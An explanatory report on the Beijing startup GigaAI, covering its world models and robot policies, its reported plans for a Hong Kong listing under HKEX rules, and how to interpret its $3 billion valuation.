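# GigaAI's planned Hong Kong listing and $3 billion valuation

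## GigaAI and the technology it works on

GigaAI is a Beijing startup that builds robots and the world models that help run them. A world model is an AI system that predicts how a physical scene will change. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong that could come as early as that year. Huang Guan, its founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that a funding round at a valuation of $3 billion was nearly complete. He said the round would make GigaAI the most valuable Chinese startup devoted to world models, and that it would be the first world-model startup in the world to go public. A Chinese-language account of the interview from the Phoenix news portal, 凤凰网科技's *世界模型开发商极佳视界最快今年上市，IPO前估值30亿美元* (2026), repeats both claims. The company soon called the listing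 report a misreading of Huang's remarks, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Completes Joint-Stock Reform, IPO on the Agenda?* (2026).

### From driving video to robots

The company's Chinese name is 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie). Its research papers and most English coverage use the name GigaAI, though China Money Network's *China’s GigaAI Leads World Model AI Startups in Race to IPO* (2026) also uses Jijia Vision. The company has been registered as Beijing GigaAI Technology Co., Ltd. since September 2026.

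Huang founded GigaAI in 2023. He spent much of his earlier career on machine vision for cars. 周 (Zhou Jiaqi, 2026) reports in *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲“世界模型第一股”* that Huang led visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips and software for assisted driving, and was a partner and vice-president for algorithms at PhiGent Robotics (鉴智机器人). He also worked at Microsoft Research Asia and Samsung's research institute in China, and has an engineering doctorate from Tsinghua University.

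Zhu Zheng, the co-founder and chief scientist, co-authored the company's 2023 driving paper and its later robot papers. In October 2026 he became director of a new General World Model laboratory in Beijing, which Yicai Global's *China’s GigaAI Opens General World Model Lab in Beijing* describes as the first such lab recognized by a provincial government in China. Lu Jiwen of Tsinghua, who heads the lab's academic committee, also co-authored the 2023 paper.

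*DriveDreamer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the company's starting point, describes a model trained on real driving recordings, whereas most earlier work had used games or simulated roads. The model takes one camera frame, a map of the lanes, boxes that mark other road users, and a series of driving actions. One part calculates how the lanes and boxes will shift as the car carries out those actions. Another part, a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, then renders the matching video. The full model can also output driving actions of its own.

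In May 2024, a few months after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Huang co-wrote, named video generation, autonomous driving and autonomous agents as the three main directions for world models. The agents included physical robots as well as programs in games. By late 2025 GigaAI was generating footage of robot arms. When the listing news broke, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described GigaAI as a startup in general-purpose robotics and embodied AI, the term for AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. Moving from driving to robotics was a large change of market, but the technical problem stayed much the same. In both, the model starts from a picture of the current scene and has to predict how an action will change it.

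### What a world model predicts

A world model assigns a probability to each possible next state of a scene, given the state now and an action taken in it:

p(next state | current state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, uses nearly this form for the one-step version.

Suppose a robot arm pushes a cup slowly across a table. The current state is the position of the cup and the gripper, and the action is a push of a few centimetres at a certain height. Pushed low, the cup slides. Pushed near the rim, it tips. Elementary mechanics gives the boundary. To keep the cup moving, the arm must push with a force equal to the cup's weight times the friction coefficient μ. At height h that force tends to turn the cup over the far edge of its base, while the weight, acting at a distance r (the radius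 of the base) from that edge, holds it down. The weight cancels from the two sides, and the cup tips when

h > r / μ

For a base radius of 3 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the boundary is at 7.5 cm, so a push at 4 cm slides the cup and a push at 9 cm knocks it over. A push at 7 cm is harder to predict. The cup slides if the coefficient is below about 0.43 and tips over if it is above, but a camera cannot measure friction, which may differ because the table is damp or the cup has a rubber foot. If the coefficient is below 0.43 in seven of ten scenes that look like this one, a good world model should return about 0.7 for "moved forward, upright" and 0.3 for "on its side". This is why the definition uses a probability and not a single forecast. A learned model does not contain the inequality and has to learn the pattern from recordings of many pushes. To predict further ahead, it uses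 its own prediction as the new current state and repeats the step, so an early mistake affects all later predictions.

"State" can mean several things here. Zhang and colleagues distinguish models that predict observations, such as camera images, from models that predict something more compact, which may be a list of numbers inside a neural network, the tracks of a few points on the cup, or physical quantities such as position, mass and friction. GigaAI's world models mostly predict video, so they represent the cup as a patch of pixels and aren't given its friction coefficient.

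A language model predicts the next piece of text. It can write that a cup pushed near the rim may fall over, but it does not output where a particular cup will be half a second from now. Huang bases his case for the field on this limitation. He told Yicai Global that artificial general intelligence cannot be limited to language and must also predict and act in three-dimensional space.

In a hand-coded simulator, engineers write down the laws of motion and then enter the shape, mass and friction of each object. Such a program would get the cup exactly right if someone had measured the friction coefficient μ. A learned model is attractive because it needs only the picture, but it is less reliable. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), world models may surpass traditional simulators in visual realism, but they are harder to control precisely, provide less information about the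 state of the scene, and produce output that is harder to verify. The two categories overlap, since Zhang and colleagues also count a physics simulator as a world model once engineers have tuned it to match a real scene.

Video generators are a borderline case of world models, and the one that matters most for GigaAI. A text-to-video system can produce a convincing clip of a sliding cup without taking a push as input, but it then can't show what a higher push would have done. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes such systems because it requires a model to predict how the future changes under actions a robot could take, in a form that helps the robot decide. However, it counts instructions in words as actions, so a video model that shows different futures for "push the cup" and "lift the cup" can qualify.

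Other uses of the term are looser. *World Models* (2026), another survey, found no universally accepted definition and noted that the label now covers video systems with no explicit notion of action. GigaAI also uses the term loosely. Yicai Global describes the company's five-level scale for what it calls general world models. Level 1 is lifelike video, suitable for short dramas and game content. Level 2 turns an understanding of the surroundings into actions that a car or robot can execute, and level 3 produces 3D spaces accurate enough to measure and navigate. Level 4 is the first to predict the physical effects of an action, as the cup example requires. Level 5 is continuous interaction among many agents in an open environment. Huang, GigaAI's chief executive, called the field relatively mature at level 1, which need not involve a world model under the definition that Hou and colleagues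 use. At level 2, he said, the field had "seen the light" but had not made a breakthrough.

### Policies, and the bodies they control

A world model does not move the arm. The part of a robot's software that does so is the policy, which turns observations and instructions into actions:

p(action | observation, instruction)

A policy takes a camera image and an instruction, such as to move a cup to the left without spilling, and returns motor commands, usually a short sequence at a time. It doesn't have to predict anything about the cup. A world model could help the policy by comparing possible pushes. For example, it might estimate a 0.3 chance of a spill for a push at 7 cm and almost no chance for one at 4 cm.

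Most general-purpose robot policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, which expressed robot actions as text tokens. Engineers build a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. The model learns what a cup is and what "to the left" means from the web data, but it learns physics only from the recorded robot actions. According to *LaLa-World* (2026), a person about to move a cup can picture how it will travel and where it will end up, while a VLA outputs only the action.

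A world-action model (WAM) outputs both:

p(future observations, action | observation, instruction)

For the cup, that means the low push and a prediction that the cup will slide left. A world model takes an action as input and predicts its consequence, whereas a WAM generates the action, which makes it a kind of policy. Most WAMs are built from a video generator, while a VLA is built from a model of images and text. Kadam and Parsa find that each inherits the weakness of the model it is built from, so WAMs handle motion better than VLAs but language worse. Some WAMs save time by not generating the predicted video while the robot is working.

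The last term is embodiment, a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and controls. The same low push requires different joint commands on an arm bolted to the table than on a humanoid, which also has to keep its balance. A policy that handles the cup well on one body may be useless on another, so developers combine data from many bodies. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes training GigaAI's policy on recordings from 16 types of robot.

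### Why investors connect world models with robots, cars and games

The Information reports that computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's startup, World Labs, and AI pioneer Yann LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised billions of dollars within a year to develop world models, which some researchers think are key to robots that work.

The argument for using world models in robotics is that real-world practice is expensive. Every push of a cup takes a robot, somebody to supervise it, and somebody to put the cup back. *GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a GigaAI paper, calls this dependence on expensive real-world data a bottleneck and proposes generated data as the way around it. Carmakers have a related problem, because the situations that matter most on a road are rare in recordings and dangerous to stage. A world model can generate them, and it might also help the car anticipate what other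 drivers will do. China Daily (2025) described carmakers and large technology companies as doubling down on world models for assisted driving.

In games, by contrast, the prediction is the product. When the player presses a key, the model returns the next frame. In *China's Response To Google's Genie*, Osawa describes Google's Project Genie, which lets users create and play in virtual worlds, and a rival "real-time world model" from the Chinese startup PixVerse.

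The three large markets have different requirements, even though one technology for all of them makes a good pitch. In a game, a falling cup only has to look convincing, but a robot needs an accurate prediction of whether a particular cup will fall. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between models that respond to camera moves or user controls and models that respond to motor commands. Only the second kind are meant to predict what a robot's own movements will do. Success with playable worlds is therefore weak evidence that a company can run a robot.

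### The product families

GigaAI's range covers both software and machines:

- DriveDreamer is the line of driving world models that began with the 2023 paper.
- GigaWorld is the equivalent for robots, and includes GigaWorld-0, which generates training data, *GigaWorld-1*, which estimates how well a policy would perform, and GigaWorld-Policy, a WAM.
- GigaBrain is the line of policies that control the robots.
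- The Maker robots are GigaAI's own general-purpose humanoids, which it sells alongside a second humanoid line, SeeLight (拾光).
- The data-collection devices record demonstrations for training: the Maker M01 on a real robot, the U-01 in a person's hand, and the E-01 from a person's own viewpoint.

Press coverage sometimes confuses world-action models with vision-language-action models (VLAs). 周 classifies GigaBrain as a world-action model, but GigaAI's own paper on version 0.7 presents it as a VLA. During post-training, which adapts a general model to a particular task or robot, a separately trained world model gives the VLA predicted images and estimates of progress. The network that outputs the actions does not learn to predict the scene.

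## What it means to say that GigaAI is seeking a listing

Reporters use "seeking a listing" for companies in at least four different positions:

- A company is talking about a listing when its managers discuss one, among themselves or with the press. Talk commits it to nothing.
- It is preparing when it takes steps that cost money or need somebody's consent, such as changing its legal form, hiring banks or asking shareholders to approve.
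- It has applied once it has submitted a listing application to the exchange.
- It has approval once the regulators have cleared the application. It still has to find buyers for the shares.

GigaAI was discussing a listing in July 2026 and preparing for one by mid-September. By early December, no one had reported that it had applied.

Some of the July coverage blurred these positions. Bloomberg reported that GigaAI was "discussing" a Hong Kong IPO, while The Standard said it "is planning" one. Outlook Business called GigaAI the closest to an IPO among the Chinese AI startups in its article, but details in the same article suggest that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, was closer, because it had already begun asking its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing.

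### Huang's interview and the company's reply

Bloomberg published its interview with Huang on 21 July 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, Huang said GigaAI was moving towards a listing. Outlook Business quotes his prediction of being first in English, and the quote does not mention a year or an exchange. In the accounts of the interview, "Hong Kong" and "as early as this year" are the reporter's words, so it is unclear how firmly Huang committed to either.

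Huang declined to tell Bloomberg whether GigaAI had approached investment bankers. Zhitong Finance's *Excellent Vision plans to reach a valuation of US$3 billion*, whose title mistranslates the company's name, reports instead that he gave no direct answer on whether it had hired a sponsor or a bank. A company needs a sponsor to apply for a listing in Hong Kong, so hiring one would have counted as preparation. His refusal is consistent with either answer, because a founder without a bank has no reason to say so, and a bank would probably have told him to keep quiet.

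GigaAI disputed the story the next morning. STAR Market Daily (科创板日报, 2026), in *极佳视界回应IPO传闻*, asked the company about media reports that it was considering a Hong Kong IPO as soon as 2026. GigaAI replied that this wording misread the founder's interview and was not information it had officially released. It added that it had disclosed everything it should have.

This denial does not rule out a listing. The sentence GigaAI objected to matches one in 周's article of the day before, which credits it to Bloomberg. It combines the claims that the company is considering an IPO, that the IPO would be in Hong Kong, and that the process could start in 2026. GigaAI did not specify which part was wrong. It also did not dispute Huang's prediction of being first or say that it had no plan to list. Companies can rule out a listing explicitly. For example, a March 2026 headline in National Business Daily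 (每日经济新闻) reported that Chaoyang Technology (朝阳科技) had no plan for now to launch a Hong Kong IPO.

The assurance about disclosure is also weak evidence. Listed Chinese companies use that wording to answer rumours because the rules require them to publish important news promptly. GigaAI was a private company with few such duties, so it could have been in advanced talks with bankers without having to disclose anything.

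The date is the detail GigaAI is most likely to have objected to. By September, reports said the company would apply at the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027, which matches the July story on Hong Kong but not on a 2026 debut. The plan could have changed in those eight weeks, though. Alternatively, Huang may have been reported accurately enough but said more than the company wanted in print. Hong Kong restricts publicity for a share offering before the prospectus, and lawyers usually advise companies to say little in the months beforehand. On either explanation, the denial is no reason to think GigaAI had given up on listing.

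### The September conversion and the reported timetable

On 16 September, National Business Daily reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO* (2026) that GigaAI had completed its joint-stock conversion and planned to apply to the Hong Kong exchange. The evidence for the conversion is much better than the evidence for the plan. Anyone can look up the conversion in China's company register, where Gasgoo notes it had recently become public. The newspaper named no source for the plan and wrote only that its reporter had learned of it.

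A Chinese limited liability company has no shares that an exchange can trade. Each owner holds a percentage of the registered capital, and if one wants to sell to an outsider, the others normally have a right of first refusal. Converting to a joint-stock company divides the capital into equal shares, which the owners receive in proportion to their old stakes and can transfer much more freely. The conversion requires legal and accounting work and the owners' consent, so by completing it GigaAI moved from discussing a listing to preparing for one.

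The conversion cannot establish that GigaAI's governance, ownership structure and financial compliance now match what a listed company needs, although Gasgoo takes it as a signal that they do. The registrar records only a legal form, and the sponsor and the exchange examine the accounts and controls later. The conversion doesn't point to Hong Kong in particular either, because a company also has to be joint-stock to list in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Gasgoo also mentions that GigaAI's financing stage now appears as "Pre-IPO", but that label describes a type of funding round, and a company can carry it without having approached any exchange.

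Another Chinese AI company, registered in Xiamen, sells image-recognition products to aviation and other industries. It became a joint-stock company on 11 June 2025 and registered in Hong Kong as a non-Hong Kong company five weeks later, according to its application document on HKEXnews, the exchange's document site. A similar registration by GigaAI would be better evidence of its choice of exchange than its conversion to a joint-stock company is.

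Citing unspecified "reports", Gasgoo wrote on 18 September that GigaAI would apply for a listing as early as the end of 2026 and, if all went smoothly, start trading in the first half of 2027. The company had not confirmed any of this.

This looks like a delay of several months compared with the July news. Part of the difference may come from loose wording, since "IPO" can mean the whole process or the first day of trading. An application in December 2026 would arguably fit 周's phrase about launching an IPO in 2026, even if the shares did not start trading that year.

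GigaAI was in the news again in October, when it opened its Beijing laboratory. By early December, there had still been no report of an application and no new company statement about a listing. The press had covered Huang's remarks widely, so it would very probably have reported an application if the exchange had published one.

### The route through Hong Kong

A mainland company that lists its own shares in Hong Kong goes through six steps:

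1. It converts to a joint-stock company. GigaAI had done this by mid-September 2026.
2. It hires sponsor banks. A sponsor investigates the company, takes responsibility to the regulators for the quality of the application, and handles their questions. Hong Kong's rules require at least two months between the sponsor's formal appointment and the application, so GigaAI would have needed a sponsor by the end of October to apply at the end of December. Neither the company nor the press has named one.
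3. It applies to the exchange with a nearly complete draft of its prospectus. Published drafts leave out the terms of the offer. The Xiamen company's document has a redaction mark wherever the number of shares should be, and even in place of the word for "offering". A public application from GigaAI would therefore contain its accounts but not its price.
4. It files with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland regulator, within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. The CSRC checks whether the listing complies with Chinese law, including the rules on national security and foreign investment. It does not judge whether the shares are a good investment, but the company cannot list until the CSRC has completed the filing.
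5. It goes before the exchange's Listing Committee, at what bankers call the hearing. By then the exchange's staff and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) have usually sent several rounds of questions.
6. It sets a price and sells the shares. The banks collect orders from large investors, and the public can apply for a portion.

The AI developer MiniMax had regulatory approval before it sold any shares in its offering. EqualOcean reported that MiniMax had completed its CSRC filing, passed its hearing, and planned to list in January 2026, which it did.

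The last step is quick. In a June 2026 prospectus on HKEXnews (2026), public applications closed at noon on a Tuesday, and the company committed to announcing the results by 11 p.m. that Thursday. The application, the CSRC filing and the hearing take months, and a company does not control how long regulators keep asking questions. A debut within six months of a December application is plausible, but it leaves little time for a difficult review.

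### The listing tests

Hong Kong's ordinary financial tests are in Rule 8.05 of the exchange's listing rules, and a company has to pass one of three. Before the exchange revised its rules in July 2026, they were:

- profits of HK$80 million in total over three years;
- revenue of HK$500 million in the latest year, and a market value of HK$4 billion at listing;
- revenue of HK$500 million in the latest year, positive operating cash flow of HK$100 million over three years, and a market value of HK$2 billion.

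Young companies with large research budgets often fail all three. In March 2023 the exchange added Chapter 18C for them, covering what it calls specialist technology companies. As Yang explains in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*, the chapter lets AI companies and others raise money from public investors without waiting years for profits. A company whose industry is not on the chapter's list can still apply if it first asks HKEX, which runs the exchange, for confidential guidance and can show the right attributes.

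The Xiamen company applied under Chapter 18C because, according to its HKEXnews summary, it could not meet any of the three ordinary tests. Its revenue had grown from 242.4 million yuan in 2023 to 443.0 million in 2025, but it had made operating losses in some years and warned that it might make net losses in the foreseeable future.

Chapter 18C divides applicants by revenue. According to JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C*, a "commercial company" originally needed at least HK$250 million of revenue from its specialist technology business in the latest audited year. Global Law Experts gives the minimum market value as HK$6 billion for a commercial company and HK$10 billion for a "pre-commercial" one, which earns less. JD Supra describes the response from applicants as lukewarm in a difficult market. The exchange and the SFC then lowered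 the minimums for three years from 1 September 2024, as Yiu reported in *Hong Kong eases listing thresholds for tech firms, SPAC deals*.

The Standard converts GigaAI's $3 billion valuation to HK$23.4 billion, which compares with the minimums as follows:

| Minimum market value under Chapter 18C | Commercial company | Pre-commercial company |
|---|---|---|
| Set in March 2023 | HK$6 billion | HK$10 billion |
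| Temporary, from September 2024 | HK$4 billion | HK$8 billion |
| GigaAI's HK$23.4 billion as a multiple of the 2023 minimum | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The exchange has since amended the chapter again, after a consultation that opened on 13 March 2026. The revised rules took effect on 24 July, three days after Huang's interview appeared. The law firm Charltons says in its summary, *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026*, that the aim was to compete better with New York and the mainland exchanges for fast-growing Chinese companies. The revision also halved the market-value requirements for companies with weighted voting rights (shares that carry extra votes). Given that aim, the exchange had little reason to raise its requirements for specialist technology companies. It would have had to more than double the strictest of the old minimums to exclude a company worth HK$23.4 billion.

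However, the test is based on expected market value at listing, not the price private investors paid some months earlier. If GigaAI counted as pre-commercial under the 2023 rule, its value could fall by 57% from the July figure before it missed the HK$10 billion minimum. That margin is comfortable, provided the funding round closed on the terms Huang described.

GigaAI's age may be a tighter constraint. Chapter 18C as first written required a company to have operated for three financial years under largely the same management, although Global Law Experts notes that the exchange may accept two in exceptional circumstances. Ownership and control must also have been stable for the 12 months before the application. GigaAI dates from 2023, so its third full calendar year ends in December 2026. A debut in the first half of 2027 would come just after that, while a debut in 2026 would have required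 the exchange to count part of 2023 or make an exception.

Passing these tests makes a company eligible to apply. The exchange must also judge the company suitable for listing, and GigaAI's valuation does not guarantee that judgement.

### Confidential filing

The exchange normally publishes an application soon after receiving it. With a confidential filing, the exchange and the SFC review the application first, and the public sees nothing until the company has passed its hearing. This lets the company keep its accounts and customer lists from competitors for several more months, and withdraw without a public failure if the review goes badly. Hong Kong opened this option to specialist technology companies in May 2025, and HKEX's July 2026 conclusions on its listing rules also covered it.

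EngineAI, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots, is the closest comparison with GigaAI. Like GigaAI, it was founded in 2023 and describes its work as embodied AI. *Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO* (Dina, 12 June 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had filed confidentially and was working with the banks China International Capital Corp and Citic Securities. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The headline presents the filing as a fact, but readers had no public document to check it against.

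Moonshot's progress toward a listing is easier to follow than GigaAI's. In July 2026, it sent its investors a formal resolution asking them to back a Hong Kong listing, which could come within six months, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The resolution was a preparatory step, but it went further than anything known about GigaAI at the time. Yang later wrote that Moonshot had reportedly filed confidentially to raise $3 billion. By 6 October, Moonshot was aiming to list in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). If the report of the filing is right, Moonshot became an applicant without any document appearing on the exchange's website.

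A company can also announce a confidential filing itself, but this doesn't fix a listing date. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a US IPO and said it had not decided on the timing.

For GigaAI, this means that the lack of a public application is only weak evidence that it had not applied. Suppose that, before looking at the news, an observer put the chance that GigaAI had applied by early December at 30%. Suppose also that 80% of companies like it file confidentially, and that half of those filings leak to the press. An application would then stay out of sight 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), and after finding nothing the observer should lower the estimate to

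(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

These inputs are guesses, but with any reasonable choice, silence makes an application less likely while leaving it quite possible. Silence is even weaker evidence here because, under the reported timetable, GigaAI would apply at the end of 2026 at the earliest, so anyone who believed the timetable would expect to see nothing by early December.

The CSRC, the mainland regulator, publishes the names of companies that have filed for overseas listings, but a company that has applied confidentially abroad can ask it to delay publication. If GigaAI applies confidentially and nobody leaks the filing, the first public sign could be the draft prospectus that the exchange requires after the hearing, when trading may be only weeks away.

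## What the $3 billion valuation measures

Until GigaAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can judge its price only by what private investors have agreed to pay. Gasgoo reports that Huang's $3 billion figure is a post-money valuation, so it includes the money the new round would bring in.

### How a funding round produces a valuation

In a funding round, a startup issues new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Multiplying that price by the number of shares that existed before the round gives the pre-money valuation. Multiplying it by all the shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation. The two differ by the cash invested:

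post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

If a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $30 each, it raises $300 million. Its pre-money valuation is $2.7 billion, its post-money valuation is $3 billion, and the new investors own 10% of it.

If the company instead had 99 million shares and sold 1 million new ones at $30 each, it would raise $30 million, a tenth as much, but its post-money valuation would still be $3 billion. GigaAI has not said how much it is raising, so its round could resemble either example.

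The $3 billion valuation is the price per share that a few investors pay for a small part of the company, multiplied by the total number of shares. This tends to overstate what the company is worth, because new investors usually receive preferred shares, with protections that the founders' ordinary shares lack. Investors will pay more per share if they get paid first when the company is sold, or if they can demand their money back.

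GigaAI has raised much less cash than its valuation. Dou reports in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* that the company raised 3.5 billion yuan between March and June 2026, by far the best-funded period in its history. That is about a sixth of $3 billion.

An IPO would probably raise less still, since companies usually sell only a small stake when they list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, aimed to raise $560 million at a $6.5 billion valuation, or about 9% of the valuation. Moonshot reportedly sought $3 billion at a $50 billion valuation, or 6%, according to Yang. At the same proportions, GigaAI would raise between $180 million and $260 million from an IPO priced at $3 billion.

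GigaAI may not list at $3 billion, though. The headline of The Standard's *Embodied AI startup GigaAI plans Hong Kong IPO at US3b valuation* applies the figure to the IPO, but the article applies it to the funding round. The IPO price will depend on what buyers offer at the time, and the share price can move away from it within hours of trading. Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou design-software company, sold shares at HK$7.62 in its April 2026 IPO, and they closed the first day at HK$18.60, 144% higher, according to Fortune (2026). Shares can also fall below the offer price, and an IPO can value a company at less than its last private round did.

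### Who has invested, and how much

周's July article lists GigaAI's funding rounds but omits two announced between its August 2025 and March 2026 entries. Pandaily's *Huawei Habo Invests in Physical AI Startup “GigaAI”* (2025) covers the first, in which Huawei's investment arm, better known in English as Hubble, was one of two lead investors. Pandaily's *Giga Vision Secures USD 28 Million in Series A2 Funding* (2025) covers the second. Giga Vision is another English name for GigaAI.

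The table combines these reports with the investor lists in Dou's article and in *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), an account of the June round by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Most of the dates are announcement dates.

| Date | Round | Amount | Investors named for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seed | In the range of 10 million yuan | None |
| September 2024 | Angel and angel+ | Nearly 50 million yuan | None |
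| February 2025 | Angel++ | Tens of millions of yuan | None |
| August 2025 | Pre-A and pre-A+ | Several hundred million yuan in total | None |
| November 2025 | A1 | In the range of 100 million yuan | Huawei Hubble and Huakong Fund (joint leads) |
| December 2025 | A2 | $28 million (about 200 million yuan) | Fortune Capital (lead), China Prosperity Capital (co-lead) |
| March 2026 | Pre-B | Nearly 1 billion yuan | See April |
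| April 2026 | B1 | About 1.5 billion yuan | For March and April together: SMIC Juyuan, a Shanghai semiconductor fund, Puhua Capital, the dairy group Yili's venture arm and others |
| June 2026 | B2 | 1 billion yuan | Lion Partners Capital, the China-Belgium Direct Equity Investment Fund, Jiantou Investment, Wanxiang Qianchao, Fosun's venture arm and others |
| July 2026 | Unnamed, "nearly complete" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

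Before the July round, the total is between 4 and 5 billion yuan, depending on what "several hundred million" means. The two rounds missing from 周's list account for only about 300 million of it, but they show that GigaAI was raising money every month or two from late 2025. Investors were therefore already interested before the much larger rounds of spring 2026.

Several investors are state-owned or manage money for the Chinese state. 智东西 writes that "national team" funds and state-owned platforms took part in the June round, but does not name them. Jiantou Investment belongs to the state-owned group China Jianyin Investment, and the Chinese and Belgian governments set up the China-Belgium fund. The Shanghai semiconductor fund invests on behalf of the city. China Prosperity Capital, which invested again in June, manages money from a national fund for small and medium-sized companies. 周 also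 names CICC Capital, part of a state-controlled investment bank, and Guangzhou Industrial Investment (广州产投), which belongs to the city of Guangzhou, but she does not say which rounds they joined. Wanxiang Qianchao, which makes car parts, and Fosun are private companies.

State money is useful to a startup and may help it get customers and permits, but it is weaker evidence about the price than money from a fund judged only on its returns. A city may accept a high price to attract a factory, and a national fund may do so to build up a domestic industry. But managers of state funds can get into trouble for losing public money, so they have reason to ask for protection if the investment goes badly.

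The repeat investors are somewhat better evidence. Three earlier investors, China Prosperity Capital, Fortune Capital and 图灵资管, put in more money in June, and Lion Partners has invested in several rounds. Existing shareholders normally see accounts that outsiders don't, so they would probably have noticed if the business was collapsing. But they also gain on paper when a new round raises the price of their existing shares.

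### From 10 billion yuan to 20 billion

GigaAI said its post-money valuation passed 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, after the April round. Three months later, Huang was talking about $3 billion, or about 20.3 billion yuan. The valuation had roughly doubled on paper. GigaAI had also raised another round in June, at a price it did not publish.

The price of a share would have risen by less than that, because each round adds shares. Suppose, for illustration, that the June investors paid the April price, and that the July round brings in 2 billion yuan. If the April valuation was exactly 10 billion, the June round would have taken it to 11 billion by adding shares alone. The July round would start from a pre-money valuation of 18.3 billion, so the share price would have gone up by a factor of

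18.3 / 11 ≈ 1.66

An April investor would then be up 66%, rather than 100%. That is still a very fast rise for a company that was about three years old.

Many AI companies' valuations rose quickly in 2026. *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the valuation of Modal, an American cloud company for AI developers, rose from $4.65 billion to $15.75 billion in five months. But Modal had more than $1 billion of annualised revenue, and GigaAI has not published a comparable figure.

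It is also unclear whether the July round closed. On 18 September, Gasgoo described the money from the three spring rounds as secured, but for the later round it still relied on Huang's remark that completion was near. Coverage from July to September gives no share price, amount or investor for the July round. A founder who says a round is nearly complete is usually describing real negotiations, but investors can still withdraw or ask for a lower price before they sign.

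The company register might help settle the matter. A Chinese limited liability company must register its shareholders, so new investors should appear there if the round closed before GigaAI became a joint-stock company in September. A joint-stock company registers only its founding shareholders, so investors who joined later might not be named until the prospectus.

As of mid-September, the highest valuation GigaAI had linked to a completed round was April's "above 10 billion yuan" (more than $1.5 billion). The $3 billion was the valuation its chief executive expected, and the company was still negotiating it.

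### The case for the price

The finance portal JRJ (金融界) makes a case for the $3 billion valuation in *三个月累计融资约35亿，极佳视界目标估值30亿美元* (2026), a short item that it labels as AI-generated. According to the item, investors are betting that world models could become the basis for training robots and self-driving cars, and that GigaAI can turn its models into revenue from software, data and engineering work. This argument assumes that robots need world models, that GigaAI's are among the best, and that the company can sell what it builds.

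The premise that robots need world models has the most general support, since real practice is slow and expensive and generated practice could replace some of it. But this only suggests that world models are useful. To show that robots need them, a developer would have to train the same policy with and without a world model, spend the same amount on each version, and run both on real robots. The money saved by leaving out the world model should go toward extra real recordings, because a competitor would buy those instead. Even a clear win for the world model would not by itself justify paying for GigaAI, because if good world models become cheap or free to download, every robot maker can use them and none of their developers may earn much.

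To rank among the best, GigaAI's models have to do well against current rivals in tests that the company did not design, preferably on robots that somebody else operates. Its supporters tend to cite its early start instead. Huang told Bloomberg that his startup began this work before Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun founded theirs, according to 凤凰网科技, and 智东西 calls GigaAI the first Chinese company to work on world models systematically. An early start may have given GigaAI more data and experience, but it doesn't show whose model predicts better now. Huang also argued that China is well placed in world models and physical uses of AI, but his Chinese competitors would share that advantage.

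Investors could get the hardest evidence on the sales premise, but it is the premise on which the public has the least. Gasgoo's *Jijia Vision Secures Another 1 Billion Yuan in Financing* describes two businesses, supplying models to industry partners and selling robots for homes and factories. GigaAI has announced orders for about 100 home robots and an agreement to deploy 1,000 industrial ones over three years. Because orders are not completed sales, an investor would want to know how many robots customers had received and paid for, what each one cost to build and support, and whether any customers had bought more.

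*China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder of Psibot, a Shanghai rival, thinks the "GPT-2 moment" of embodied AI is two years away. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote fluent text but came before the large commercial market for chatbots. 智东西 is more hopeful, writing that GigaAI is bringing forward the "GPT-3 moment", the next stage in the same analogy. If the Psibot founder is right, the field won't reach even the earlier stage until mid-2028, at least a year after the reported date for GigaAI's listing. His caution deserves some weight because his own company also depends on investors' optimism.

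None of this makes $3 billion an irrational price. Venture investors expect most of their companies to disappoint and pay for the chance of a very large success. Suppose an investor gives a 70% chance that robots will need world models, a 40% chance that GigaAI will then be among the leaders, and a 50% chance that it will then turn this into large sales. The chance that all of it happens is

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14

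If GigaAI would be worth nothing without success, a $3 billion price is reasonable if success would make it worth about $21 billion (3 / 0.14), ignoring the years of waiting and the new shares issued along the way. These probabilities are invented, but they show how sensitive the price is to small changes in them. The same $21 billion success would support a price of about $1.5 billion, close to the April valuation, if each probability were 10 percentage points lower, and about $5 billion if each were 10 points higher. Slightly more optimism about each premise would therefore be enough to double the price between April and July, without any change in the business.

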